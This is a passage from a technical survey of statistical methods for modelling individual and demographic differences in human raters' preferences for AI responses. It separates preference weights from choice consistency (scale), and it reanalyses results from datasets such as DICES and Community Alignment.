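Learned features are a good choice for predicting individuals' preferences, or for adapting a language model to them, when nobody knows which criteria matter. Training requires several judgments from each of many raters, labeled by rater, and preferably some pairs that more than one rater has judged. A new rater should supply at least about ten answers, and the personal weights should predict that rater's other choices better than average weights on the same features do.

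Learned features are a poor choice for explaining how raters differ. A weight of 0.8 on the third feature has no meaning outside one trained model, and training the same network again may produce different features. Named criteria are better for this purpose, even if they predict somewhat less well.

Researchers can combine the two by having the trained model predict each rater's reward gaps on a common set of pairs, then regressing those gaps on the scores for named criteria. The predicted rewards don't depend on M, so in the example all four versions of the features would give weights of (1, 1) for the first rater and (0.5, 2) for the second. Errors in the predictions carry over into the weights, and leaving out a criterion distorts the weights as it would in any regression. The unexplained variation indicates how much of a rater's predicted preferences the named criteria don't capture.

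## Telling different weights from different amounts of noise

All of these methods estimate weights from choices, which depend on both what a rater values and how consistently the rater judges. If one rater's estimated weights are all twice as large as another's, the first rater may care more about every criterion or may just choose less randomly. The logit choice model multiplies all of a rater's weights w_a by a consistency factor β_a, usually called the scale. Doubling the scale and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices identify only the product β_a w_a, which is what software reports as the rater's weights.

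Suppose three raters have estimated weights on helpfulness and safety of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). If response A is 2 units more helpful than B and 1 unit less safe, they pick A with probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.50. If A is instead 1 unit more helpful and 1 unit less safe, the first two are indifferent, while the third picks A with probability 0.27. The first two raters make the same trade-off but differ in how consistently they apply it, while the third gives safety twice as much weight as helpfulness.

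Researchers can split the product into weights and a scale by adopting a convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and the remaining factor is the scale. Researchers can also fix one of the weights at 1. The table shows the three raters' scales under each convention.

| Estimated weights | Scale if helpfulness has a weight of 1 | Scale if safety has a weight of 1 | Scale if weights sum to 1 |
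|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second rater's scale is twice the first's under every convention. The third rater's scale is equal to the first's, one and a half times as large, or twice as large, depending on the convention. Comparing scales therefore makes sense for raters who share a trade-off, but for other raters the result depends on an arbitrary choice of convention.

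A careful rater can have a small scale because the model omits criteria the rater uses. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define differences in scale as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the model, relative to the factors in it. A rater who reliably picks the funnier response will appear noisy in a model that contains only helpfulness and safety.

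### Comparing ratios of weights

The scale multiplies every weight, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another. The ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight is 1 for the first two raters and 2 for the third, however consistent they are.

Ratios of weights become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose a rater's estimated weights are 0.1 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and the helpfulness weight has a standard error of 0.2. The ratio of safety to helpfulness is 10. It would be 3.3 if the helpfulness weight were one standard error higher, and −10 if it were one standard error lower. A small change in the data could therefore change the conclusion from the rater putting safety far ahead of helpfulness to the rater disliking helpfulness.

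Averaging ratios over raters makes matters worse. If the helpfulness weights in the denominator follow a normal distribution, some will be arbitrarily close to zero, and the average ratio doesn't exist. Hess and Train warn against this when price is the denominator, and Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, adds that other distributions reaching zero can cause the same problem. Rewriting the model to estimate the ratio directly doesn't help when each rater has fixed weights. Hess shows that the two versions have the same likelihood and give the same estimates and standard errors.

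An alternative is to treat a rater's weights as an arrow and compare directions. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, weights of (1, 1) and (2, 2) both point at 45 degrees, and (1, 2) points at 63. The rater with the unstable ratio points at 84 degrees, and moving the helpfulness weight by one standard error in either direction changes this to 73 or 96, which is suitably modest. With more than two criteria, the cosine of the angle between two raters' weights measures how similar their directions are, provided the criteria have comparable units. If all of a rater's weights are near zero, the direction is unreliable too, but then the choices contain little information about that rater's trade-offs.

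### The dispute in choice modelling

Economists and marketing researchers have argued about scale for decades. From the late 1990s, Louviere and co-authors argued that much of the variation in people's weights that mixed logit models estimate may be variation in scale. Some researchers suggested that most people make similar trade-offs and differ mainly in consistency. Others developed models that measure both kinds of difference by giving each person a random scale as well as random weights. The best known is the generalised multinomial logit model (G-MNL).

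Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accepted that people differ in scale but argued that random coefficients models can't measure those differences. The likelihood depends only on the distribution of β_a w_a, the product of scale and weights. A model that multiplies a random scale by random weights is another way of specifying that distribution. If it fits better, that may be because it gives the distribution a more flexible shape.

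They illustrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood; values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Assumed distribution of the weights | No separate scale | Separate random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | −11,379 | −10,257 |
| Normal, independent | −9,664 | −9,367 |
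| Normal, correlated | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,327 | −9,324 |

Adding a random scale to a model with correlated normal weights improves the fit by 307 points, which earlier studies would have taken as proof that scale varies. But Hess and Rose gave the scale a lognormal distribution, and multiplying a normal weight by a lognormal scale produces a skewed, long-tailed distribution that a normal model can't reproduce. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so adding a scale to correlated lognormal weights gives a formally equivalent model. It improves the fit by only 3 points, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error.

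A model with independent lognormal weights and a random scale fits the choices almost exactly as well as one with correlated lognormal weights and no random scale, so the choices don't show which is right. The first model implies that people differ enormously in consistency, while the second implies that people who care more about time also tend to care more about money, with a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of the two weights.

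But the two models imply nearly the same variation in people's trade-offs, as calculated from the published estimates. The logarithm of the ratio between the time and cost weights has a standard deviation of 1.53 in the first model and 1.55 in the second. So under Hess and Rose's argument, researchers can still find out whether people make different trade-offs, but not why some people's weights are larger on all criteria.

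Assuming that only scale varies can distort the estimated trade-off. In the Danish data, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was 37.91 kroner in the model with the same weights for everyone. Allowing people to differ in scale but not in trade-offs reduced the estimate to 8.65 kroner, even though it improved the fit by more than 1,100 points.

### Why correlations between weights matter

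Suppose half of a pool of raters have weights of (0.5, 0.5) and the other half have weights of (1.5, 1.5). All the raters make the same trade-off between the two criteria. For each criterion, the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two weights are perfectly correlated. A model that assumes independent weights would reproduce the means and standard deviations, but it would also predict raters with weights of (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and therefore differences in trade-offs that don't exist.

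Estimating the correlations avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show how much of a correlation comes from scale. Hess and Train give the example of an energy-efficiency programme in which the weights on rebates and on cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. People who respond to one incentive may also respond to the other, which would raise the correlation, as would differences in scale. Some people may want rebates because they dislike borrowing, which would lower it. The 0.3 combines all three effects, and there is no way to separate them using the choices alone.

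Assuming independence also constrains the results, and Hess shows that the constraint depends on whether researchers apply the assumption to weights or to ratios. If the ratio of safety to helpfulness is independent of the helpfulness weight, raters who care more about helpfulness must on average also care more about safety, as long as the average ratio is positive. If the two weights are independent and positive, raters who care more about helpfulness will tend to have a lower ratio. The two assumptions can therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same raters.

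The next table applies Hess and Train's comparison of models to raters.

| Model | Can trade-offs differ? | Can scale differ? | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-only | No | Yes | Differences in trade-offs can show up as differences in scale |
| Mixed logit, independent weights | Yes | No | Ratios may seem to vary too much or too little |
| G-MNL in its usual form | Yes | Yes | One parameter has to represent every correlation between weights |
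| Mixed logit, all correlations | Yes | Yes | The share due to scale remains unknown |
| Latent classes | Yes, between classes | Yes, between classes | Two classes may differ only in scale |
| Scale-adjusted latent classes | Yes, between classes | Yes, also within classes | Other differences within a class can show up as scale |

With five criteria, a mixed logit with all correlations has ten correlation parameters, while G-MNL has one. Hess and Train recommend the mixed logit if researchers want to allow for every kind of correlation, but don't consider it compulsory. They cite Keane and Wasi's comparison on ten datasets, in which the best-fitting restrictions varied by dataset. If G-MNL fits no worse than the full model, researchers can conclude only that the correlations look as they would if scale were their only source.

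Scale alone can't explain some patterns. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer prose while most prefer lists, and a positive scale can't reverse the sign of a weight. If raters differed only in scale, the standard deviation of every weight would also be the same multiple of its average size. In Community Alignment, that multiple is 1.14 for prose and 0.56 for concrete suggestions. Even if scale accounted for all of the variation on concrete suggestions and were independent of raters' weights, the weights on prose would still need a standard deviation of about 0.32 apart from scale, compared with the estimated total of 0.42. Most of the disagreement over prose therefore can't come from scale, provided that each rater has the same scale on both features.

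### Models that give each rater a scale

Crowdsourcing research often makes the scale-only assumption. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes two such models, CrowdBT and CrowdTCV, which give each item one score shared by all raters and each rater a level of reliability. Raters whose choices fit the shared scores poorly have less influence on the result. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version in which a rater's scale can be negative, to represent someone who systematically reverses the shared ranking.

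These models work well if the raters are trying to find the same answer. If raters have different priorities, the models can make an unusual rater look unreliable. Suppose most raters give helpfulness and safety weights of (1, 1), and one cares only about safety, with weights of (0, 1.4). If the two criteria vary independently and by the same amount, this rater is as decisive as the others and as consistent on repeated items. But a scale-only model built around the majority's weights would give this rater a scale of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the others. Reducing the influence of raters with low scales would then suppress a minority view.

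*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb et al., 2025) used a similar model for psychiatric questions without a single correct answer. Eight clinicians rated the validity of five possible answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons. The model gives each clinician an offset and a slope, which can represent how strict the clinician is and how sharply they separate the answers. The researchers regard most of the variation between the clinicians as legitimate. But the model uses the same underlying answer scores for every clinician, so it can't represent two clinicians who consistently weigh a patient's safety and liberty differently.

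### What repeats and other measurements add

Repeated items don't separate the scale from the weights, because a rater with weights of (2, 2) has the same chance of repeating an answer whether the 2 comes from strong preferences or from little noise. But they help separate noise from criteria that nobody scored. Suppose a rater's estimated weights are (0.3, 0.3), and the differences between paired responses on the two criteria are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the model is right, the rater should give the same answer to only about 52% of repeated pairs. If the rater gives the same answer to 80%, most of what looked like noise must be a stable preference for something else.

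To find out whether larger weights reflect stronger preferences, researchers need information from outside the choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has one solution, for a reward model that estimates both the average utility of a response and how much that utility varies. Pairwise comparisons can't identify both, but two additional judgments of each response against fixed standards can. Suppose the standards are "acceptable", at a utility of 0, and "excellent", at a utility of 1. If the utility is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, the probability of passing a standard t is

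$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{r - t}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a response counts as acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 50% of the time, then r = 1 and s = 1. If the first figure is 69% instead, r is still 1 but s is 2. Two equations are enough for the two unknowns.

Applying this to individual raters would require them all to mean the same thing by "acceptable" and "excellent". If a lenient rater sets both standards lower, the equations give that rater's responses a higher average utility. If a rater places the two standards further apart than others do, the equations understate that rater's noise.

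Hess and Rose suggest two other options. Researchers can link the scale to a measured variable, such as how complex a choice is, or combine the choices with a separate measurement, such as how engaged a person was with the survey. Both require care because whatever affects the scale may also affect the weights. For example, raters who work fast may choose more randomly, and they may also give more weight to length, which is visible at a glance.

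A single scale per rater can be too simple. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who give some comparisons more attention than others. Constant attention only rescales the rewards, but varying attention can change the apparent trade-offs and even reverse the ranking of responses. Suppose a rater has weights of (1, 1) but gives half as much attention to pairs that differ in safety, perhaps because the safety issues are technical. The weights estimated from pairs that differ on one criterion at a time would be (1, 0.5), so even the ratio would be wrong. Repeating the pairs wouldn't reveal the error, because a rater who really cared half as much about safety would judge them just as inconsistently.

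### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a formula that divides the agreement between two people's numerical scores into how similar their priorities are and how consistently each person applies them. It comes from work on Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how people combine several imperfect cues to judge something they can't observe directly. In 1965 Kenneth Hammond used the model to study disagreements between people whose interests don't conflict but who combine the cues differently.

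Suppose two raters score the same set of responses. A separate linear regression for each rater predicts the scores from the criteria. The correlation between the two raters' scores is then

$$r = G R_1 R_2 + C \sqrt{1 - R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_2^2}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- r is the correlation between the two raters' actual scores, which measures their agreement.
- R₁ and R₂ measure how well the criteria predict each rater's scores. R₁ is the correlation between the first rater's actual scores and the scores that the regression predicts for that rater, and R₂ is the same for the second rater.
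- G is the correlation between the two raters' predicted scores. It equals 1 if their weights are proportional.
- C is the correlation between the residuals, the parts of the two raters' scores that the regressions don't predict.

Regression splits each score into a prediction and a residual, and the residuals are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the same criteria. The two raters can therefore agree only through their predictions, which gives the equation's first term, or through their residuals, which gives the second.

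When C is 0, two raters with identical weights and a consistency of 0.7 each have an agreement of 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Two raters whose weights produce predictions that correlate at only 0.6, but who each have a consistency of 0.9, have almost the same agreement, 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.49. If each rater judged more carefully, or scored every response many times and took the average, the first pair would come to agree almost perfectly, but the second pair's agreement could not rise above 0.6.

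G depends on the relative sizes of a rater's weights, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. But it also depends on the responses being rated. For the raters with weights of (1, 1) and (0.5, 2), G is 0.86 if helpfulness and safety are uncorrelated and equally variable. It rises to 0.94 if their correlation is 0.5 and falls to 0.69 if it is −0.5. When helpful responses also tend to be safe, raters with different priorities give similar scores. Researchers who want to know how much two raters' priorities differ should therefore compare the weights as well as G.

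R can be low because a rater is inconsistent, but also because the rater relies on a criterion that nobody scored or combines the criteria non-linearly. If both raters respond to the same missing criterion, C will be positive. With identical weights and R₁ = R₂ = 0.7, agreement is 0.49 when C = 0 and 0.75 when C = 0.5.

Repeated scores can again help, by separating noise from stable variance that the criteria don't explain. If a rater's first and second scores for the same responses correlate at 0.8, about 80% of the variance is stable. If the criteria predict the scores with an R of 0.7, they account for 49% of the variance. Another 31% is stable but unexplained, and the other 20% is noise.

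R can also look too high when the regression has many criteria and few judgments, so it's best to calculate it on judgments that weren't used to fit the regression. In *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe a study in which 16 insurance managers evaluated job candidates. On new cases, R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If C is 0, agreement between the least and most predictable managers would be only 0.32, even if their weights were identical.

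The equation needs scores from raters who judged the same items, so it suits PluriHarms well.

### Is a stable difference noise?

In 1976 Berndt Brehmer reviewed the experiments that followed from Hammond's work. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) summarises them. In a typical experiment, two people first learned separately to rely on different cues. They then worked together on new problems, judging each one individually, discussing their judgments until they reached a joint answer, and then reconsidering privately.

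The participants' weights became more similar, but their disagreement hardly shrank. They gave up their old way of judging faster than they adopted a new one, so their judgments became less consistent. For example, a pair might start with G = 0.5 and a consistency of 0.9 each, and finish with G = 0.9 and a consistency of 0.67 each. By the equation, their agreement would be about 0.40 both times. Brehmer also warned that people who can't find a systematic reason for a disagreement tend to suspect each other's motives.

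Raters of AI responses usually work alone, and nobody has trained them to disagree, so these experiments may not apply directly to them. But the experiments suggest a risk for companies that hold discussions to align their raters. A discussion could bring the raters' weights closer together while their agreement stayed the same, and managers who looked only at agreement would conclude that the discussion had failed.

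Researchers disagree about whether stable differences between people count as noise. In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments. They distinguish "occasion noise", which makes one person judge the same case differently at different times, from "stable pattern noise", which comes from lasting differences in how people judge. Doherty and colleagues object to the second term because they think a person's consistent way of judging reflects goals, values, training and experience. They argue that these differences are often honest differences of opinion that deserve examination.

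In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also treat disagreement as more than noise and train language models to predict what share of people would prefer each response. This keeps minority opinions visible, but a predicted 50–50 split could mean either two groups with opposite preferences or a population of indifferent people. The training labels also came from a language model playing different personas, so the work doesn't show which of these is more common among human raters.

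Much of the dispute is about which differences between raters count as "unwanted". Doherty and colleagues themselves describe an American agency whose investigators imposed different fines on trucking companies for identical violations. A company has good reason to object if its fine depends on which investigator it gets, even if each investigator is consistent and sincere. The same kind of difference is harmless when two people want answers of different lengths. Coyne draws a similar line between raters who apply a developer's standards and raters who represent a population. Whether or not a difference is wanted, researchers first need to know if it comes from occasion noise, which retraining raters can't remove, or from different priorities, which averaging repeated judgments can't remove.

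### Testing for different weights

A practical test starts with three models: the pooled model, a scale-only model and a full-weight model (the hierarchical model with correlated weights). Each is fitted to part of every rater's judgments and used to predict the rest. All three should treat position bias the same way.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because changing a rater's scale never changes which response the model predicts the rater will prefer. A better measure is log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Lower values mean better predictions.

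The next table shows the expected log loss, with unlimited data, for two pools in which half the raters have one set of weights and half have another. In every pair, one response is 2 units better on one criterion and equal on the other.

| Raters' weights | Pooled | Scale-only | Full-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | 0.437 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.387 |

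In the first pool, raters differ only in scale, and the full-weight model does no better than the scale-only model. In the second, only the full-weight model improves on the pooled model. All three models would have an accuracy of 84% in both pools, since every rater usually picks the better response. The difference in the second pool is much clearer on pairs where one response is 2 units more helpful and the other is 2 units safer. On these pairs, the pooled model can do no better than chance, while the full-weight model is right 88% of the time.

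With real data, the full-weight model may fail to beat the scale-only model because each rater supplied too few judgments, so this result doesn't prove that raters share the same trade-offs. The full-weight model may also win because its distribution is more flexible, as Hess and Rose pointed out. To guard against this, researchers can simulate choices from the fitted scale-only model, refit all the models to the simulated data, and see how often the full-weight model wins by as much as it did on the real data. If that almost never happens, differences in scale of the kind the scale-only model assumes are unlikely to explain the original win.

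The second test randomly reassigns the judgments on each pair of responses among the raters who judged that pair. Each pair keeps its split of votes and each rater keeps the same list of pairs, but the shuffle removes any link between a rater's judgments on different pairs. If personal weights predict held-out choices no better on the real data than on the shuffled data, there is no evidence that the raters differ consistently.

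For example, suppose many raters judge the same 20 pairs of responses, and half the raters pick the more helpful response 73% of the time while the other half pick it 27% of the time. The number of times a rater picks the more helpful response has a standard deviation of about 5.0. After shuffling, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2.

A difference in scale alone would also pass this test. If the raters' weights are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and one response in each pair is 2 units more helpful and otherwise equal, the standard deviation is 2.7 before shuffling and 1.6 after. Shuffling shows that raters differ persistently, and comparing the scale-only and full-weight models shows whether they differ in their trade-offs. Shuffling also requires several raters per item, so it wouldn't work on most of PRISM.

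The third test splits each rater's judgments in half, estimates the weights separately from each half, and correlates the two sets of estimates across raters. If the halves differ only because of sampling error, the expected correlation for a criterion equals the shrinkage factor B, calculated with the standard error from half the judgments. With 67 choices, the number made by Community Alignment's median rater, the expected correlation is at best about 0.59 for the weight on prose and 0.29 for a feature with a spread of 0.22. The standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), converts a correlation of 0.59 between halves to a reliability of about 0.75 for the estimate from all 67 choices.

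Differences in scale also produce a correlation between halves, because a consistent rater will have large weights in both. Researchers should therefore compare the directions of the weights, or their ratios where the denominator is safely above zero. They should also split the judgments by session and by topic, because a passing mood can look like a lasting preference if both halves come from the same session. Repeated copies of an item should stay in the same half, since a rater who remembers the first answer would otherwise make the halves look more alike.

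The split-half check by Movva and colleagues divided the raters into two groups instead of dividing each rater's judgments. They ranked the features within each group by the spread of raters' weights, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77 under either of two standard methods for estimating that spread. This is good evidence that some features are more divisive than others. But no rater appears in both groups, so it provides no evidence that any individual's weights are stable. It also doesn't rule out that raters differ only in scale. In that case, each feature's spread would be proportional to the size of its average weight, and the two groups would still rank the features in much the same order.

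## Estimating weights for demographic groups

In one DICES conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully went along with it. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters marked this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. This gap could arise because Black raters mark more conversations of every kind as unsafe, or because they react more strongly to racial violence in particular. Only the second explanation involves a difference in weights, and one conversation isn't enough to distinguish between them.

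Suppose three groups score prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The first gives harmless prompts an average of 20 and dangerous ones 60. The second gives 35 and 75, so it is stricter throughout but puts no more weight on danger than the first. The third gives 20 and 80, so it puts more weight on danger than the other two.

### A model with groups and raters

For scores, a model that keeps level and weights apart is

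$$\text{score}_a = (c + c_g + c_a) + (w + \delta_g + u_a) \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

Here g is rater a's group. The constant c_g is the group's overall severity and c_a is the rater's departure from it. The list δ_g holds the group's departures from the average weights, and u_a holds the rater's departures from the group's weights. Statisticians call δ_g a group-by-criterion interaction. For pairwise comparisons, the constants drop out:

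$$P_a(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big((w + \delta_g + u_a) \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big), \qquad u_a \sim \text{Normal}(0, \Sigma)$$

This is the hierarchical model with a separate average for each group.

It is tempting to leave out u_a, since the question is about groups. But the regression then treats 67 choices by one person like single choices by 67 people. If a group happens to include a few raters who love prose, their many choices look like independent evidence about the whole group. With R raters making n choices each, the true standard error of the group's average weight is about √((τ² + s²/n)/R), while the simpler model reports √(s²/(nR)). The reported figure is too small by a factor of

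$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{n\tau^2}{s^2}}$$

For the weight on prose in Community Alignment (τ = 0.42), with 67 choices per rater and s² = 4, the factor is 2.0. A test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 32%. Collecting more choices from the same people increases the rate, to about 65% at 400 choices each. Giving each rater a personal constant doesn't fix the problem, because the test concerns weights, and a constant doesn't let the weights vary within groups.

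### Severity and sensitivity in DICES

Homan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. American and Indian raters rated DICES-990 in the first two phases, and Americans balanced by race, gender and age rated DICES-350 in the third. The models treat Safe, Unsure and Unsafe as steps on a continuous scale of perceived danger, and the coefficients below are in units of the standard deviation of the momentary noise. Homan and colleagues exponentiate the coefficients and call the results odds ratios, which would be correct for a logit model but not for the probit model they use.

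Every model includes a constant for each rater and each conversation. The additive models include race, gender, age and education separately, and the intersectional models also combine race with each of the other three. The term "intersectional" comes from Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that belonging to two groups at once can bring experiences that neither group alone accounts for. A second set of models covers the 656 conversations for which experts had labelled the degree of harm. In the fullest of these, each rater also has their own sensitivity to harm, equivalent to u_a.

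| Result | Estimate (95% interval) | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between women and men: East Asian minus White raters | −0.77 (−1.46 to −0.08) | Overall severity |
| Gap between women and men: South Asian minus White raters | +0.45 (−0.14 to 1.04) | Overall severity |
| Trend from younger to older raters | −0.43 (−0.60 to −0.26) | Overall severity |
| Effect of expert-rated harm on White raters | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.55) | Sensitivity |
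| Extra effect of harm on Indigenous raters | +0.23 (0.03 to 0.43) | Sensitivity |
| Extra effect of harm on Latine raters | +0.14 (−0.10 to 0.38) | Sensitivity |
| Extra effect of harm on South Asian raters | +0.09 (−0.04 to 0.22) | Sensitivity |

The results on race and gender are thus about severity. Among White raters, women judged conversations 0.24 units more severely than men did. Among South Asian raters the gap was 0.69, and among East Asian raters it ran the other way, at −0.52. The paper reads the −0.77 as a comparison between East Asian women and White men, but it is a difference between two gender gaps. The age result also concerns severity: younger raters marked more conversations unsafe. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the coefficient, the plot and the discussion all agree on this one.)

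In Homan and colleagues' additive model, South Asian raters were 1.12 units stricter than White raters (0.78 to 1.48), and East Asian raters were 0.64 units more lenient (0.27 to 1.01). This suggests that race matters on its own, although Homan and colleagues conclude that it matters only in combination with other factors. The race coefficients look weak in their intersectional model because there they describe only the reference group, college-educated men in the first phase. Some of the South Asian difference may be a difference between India and the United States, since the models have no term for country.

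Only the harm labels bear on sensitivity, and their clearest result is for Indigenous raters. Their estimated chance of marking a conversation unsafe rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, a gain of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for White raters. This threefold gap overstates the difference in sensitivity. On the underlying scale, I calculate from the published coefficients that the shift is about 0.89 for Indigenous raters and 0.57 for White raters, or roughly one and a half times as large.

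Indigenous raters start from a higher level, 20%, where the same shift changes the percentage more. The White raters' shift would already take them to 39%.

The third phase contained more dangerous conversations, and South Asian raters' severity increased much more than White raters' in that phase. Homan and colleagues took this as a hint that South Asian raters were more sensitive, but the raters also differed between phases. When they tested the idea with the harm labels, they found weak evidence for it among South Asian raters.

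Combining traits hardly improved the models' predictions. On a measure of expected fit to new data, where higher is better, the additive model scored −47,374 and the intersectional model −47,349. On the conversations with harm labels, giving each rater a personal sensitivity improved the score by 39 points, and combining race with the other traits then added only 4. The model without any traits scored about 9,000 points lower on the full data, but it probably covered more ratings, since 44 raters hadn't reported their race.

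### Group tests on Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues looked for group differences in pairwise choices. For each discovered feature and each trait, they fitted one regression with a shared weight and one in which every group had its own offset:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta_j + \delta_{j,g})\, z_j + \gamma \ell\big)$$

A likelihood-ratio test then showed whether the offsets improved the fit more than chance would. Seventeen combinations of trait and feature passed after a correction for the number of features.

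Neither regression has a term for the individual rater, so the test treats repeated judgments by one person as independent. The last column of the next table corrects for this roughly, assuming 67 choices per rater, the published spread of each weight and a comparison of two groups.

| Trait | Feature | Published p-value | Rough p-value with rater effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
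| Country | Drafts written as plain prose | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Education | Prose instead of a list | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 |
| Age | Prose instead of a list | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 |
| Politics | Sustainability | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 |
| Gender | Prose instead of a list | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |

With 31 features, a p-value has to be below about 0.0016 to count as significant. The results on politics and country would meet this threshold, but the three on prose would not. The prose results are the least reliable because individuals differ most over prose, so a few unusual raters can easily make groups appear to differ. A safer test shuffles the trait labels among raters, keeping each person's choices together, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones.

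A statistically reliable difference between groups can still be small, because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, and Community Alignment has a great deal of data. Movva and colleagues don't report effect sizes for groups or which groups like a feature more. If the test on politics and cultural content used 100,000 comparisons, split evenly between two political groups, a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ would correspond to a difference of only 0.09 between the groups' weights. One group would choose a response with one standard deviation more cultural or spiritual content about 45% of the time, and the other would choose it about 42% of the time. The split between groups would explain about 5% of the variance in raters' weights on this feature.

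### Testing for equal weights under unequal scale

Groups, like individual raters, can differ in scale as well as in trade-offs. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, proposed a test in two steps that allows for this. It needs three versions of the logit choice model:

1. Each group has its own weights. Call the sum of the groups' log-likelihoods L_separate.
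2. The groups share the same weights, but one group's are all multiplied by a factor that the model estimates. Call this log-likelihood L_scale.
3. The groups share the same weights and the same scale, giving L_pooled.

The first step compares versions 1 and 2:

$$\lambda_1 = 2\,(L_{\text{separate}} - L_{\text{scale}})$$

With two groups and K criteria, version 1 has 2K parameters and version 2 has K + 1, so under equal trade-offs λ₁ follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. A large value means that the groups make different trade-offs, and the test stops there, because their scales are no longer comparable. Otherwise the second step computes

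$$\lambda_2 = 2\,(L_{\text{scale}} - L_{\text{pooled}})$$

with one degree of freedom. A large value here means that the groups differ in scale.

Suppose each group makes 1,000 choices between responses that differ by one unit of helpfulness and 1,000 between responses that differ by one unit of safety, and picks each response exactly as often as the group's weights imply.

| Weights of the two groups | L_separate | L_scale | L_pooled | Result |
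|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | −1,895 | −1,895 | −1,968 | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 146: only the scale differs |
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | −2,112 | −2,126 | −2,149 | λ₁ = 27: the trade-offs differ |

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so the test classifies both cases correctly. Testing for equal weights without allowing for scale would have flagged both.

With a single criterion, K − 1 is zero and the first step is impossible. The tests on Community Alignment come close to this because they let only one feature's weight differ between groups at a time. For instance, education was associated with the weights on prose, concrete suggestions and cultural content, which all have large average weights. Groups that differed only in how carefully they chose would produce the same pattern.

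The basic test also ignores rater effects, so it overstates certainty and can make disagreement within a group look like a smaller scale. Researchers can avoid both problems by running the comparison on hierarchical models.

### Small groups and many comparisons

The DICES data contain only 10 Indigenous raters, compared with 48 White raters. Within groups, raters' overall severity has a standard deviation of about 0.81, so the averages of samples of these sizes would typically differ by about 0.28 even if the groups' true averages were identical and everyone rated an unlimited number of conversations. Splitting a small group makes these chance differences larger. Homan and colleagues highlight that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were especially strict, but the interval for this effect runs from −0.23 to 2.75 and the estimate is based on a handful of people.

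Large models also involve many comparisons. The fullest DICES model has 56 terms that combine race with other variables, and three of their 95% intervals exclude zero, about as many as chance alone would produce. The three are for East Asian raters' gender gap, their age trend, and Indigenous raters' sensitivity to harm. The evidence is strongest for the age trend. The Indigenous result would not hold after correcting for 56 tests.

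Movva and colleagues corrected for the number of features but not for the number of traits. If they tested all 31 features against five traits, they ran 155 tests, and 11 of their 17 results would remain significant after correcting for all 155. That count does not account for repeated judgments.

Researchers can shrink the group estimates instead of setting a stricter threshold, by assuming that the δ_g come from a common distribution. The estimated extra sensitivities to harm of the seven non-White groups have a variance of 0.012, and their average squared standard error is 0.010, so most of the variation between groups could be sampling error. Shrinkage would reduce the Indigenous estimate from 0.23 to about 0.09. This calculation is rough because there are only seven groups, but it suggests that the evidence that Indigenous raters are especially sensitive to harm is weak. A firmer estimate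 would require recruiting more Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that ten people can't represent a category that combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Pacific Islander and other communities.

### Groups found from judgments

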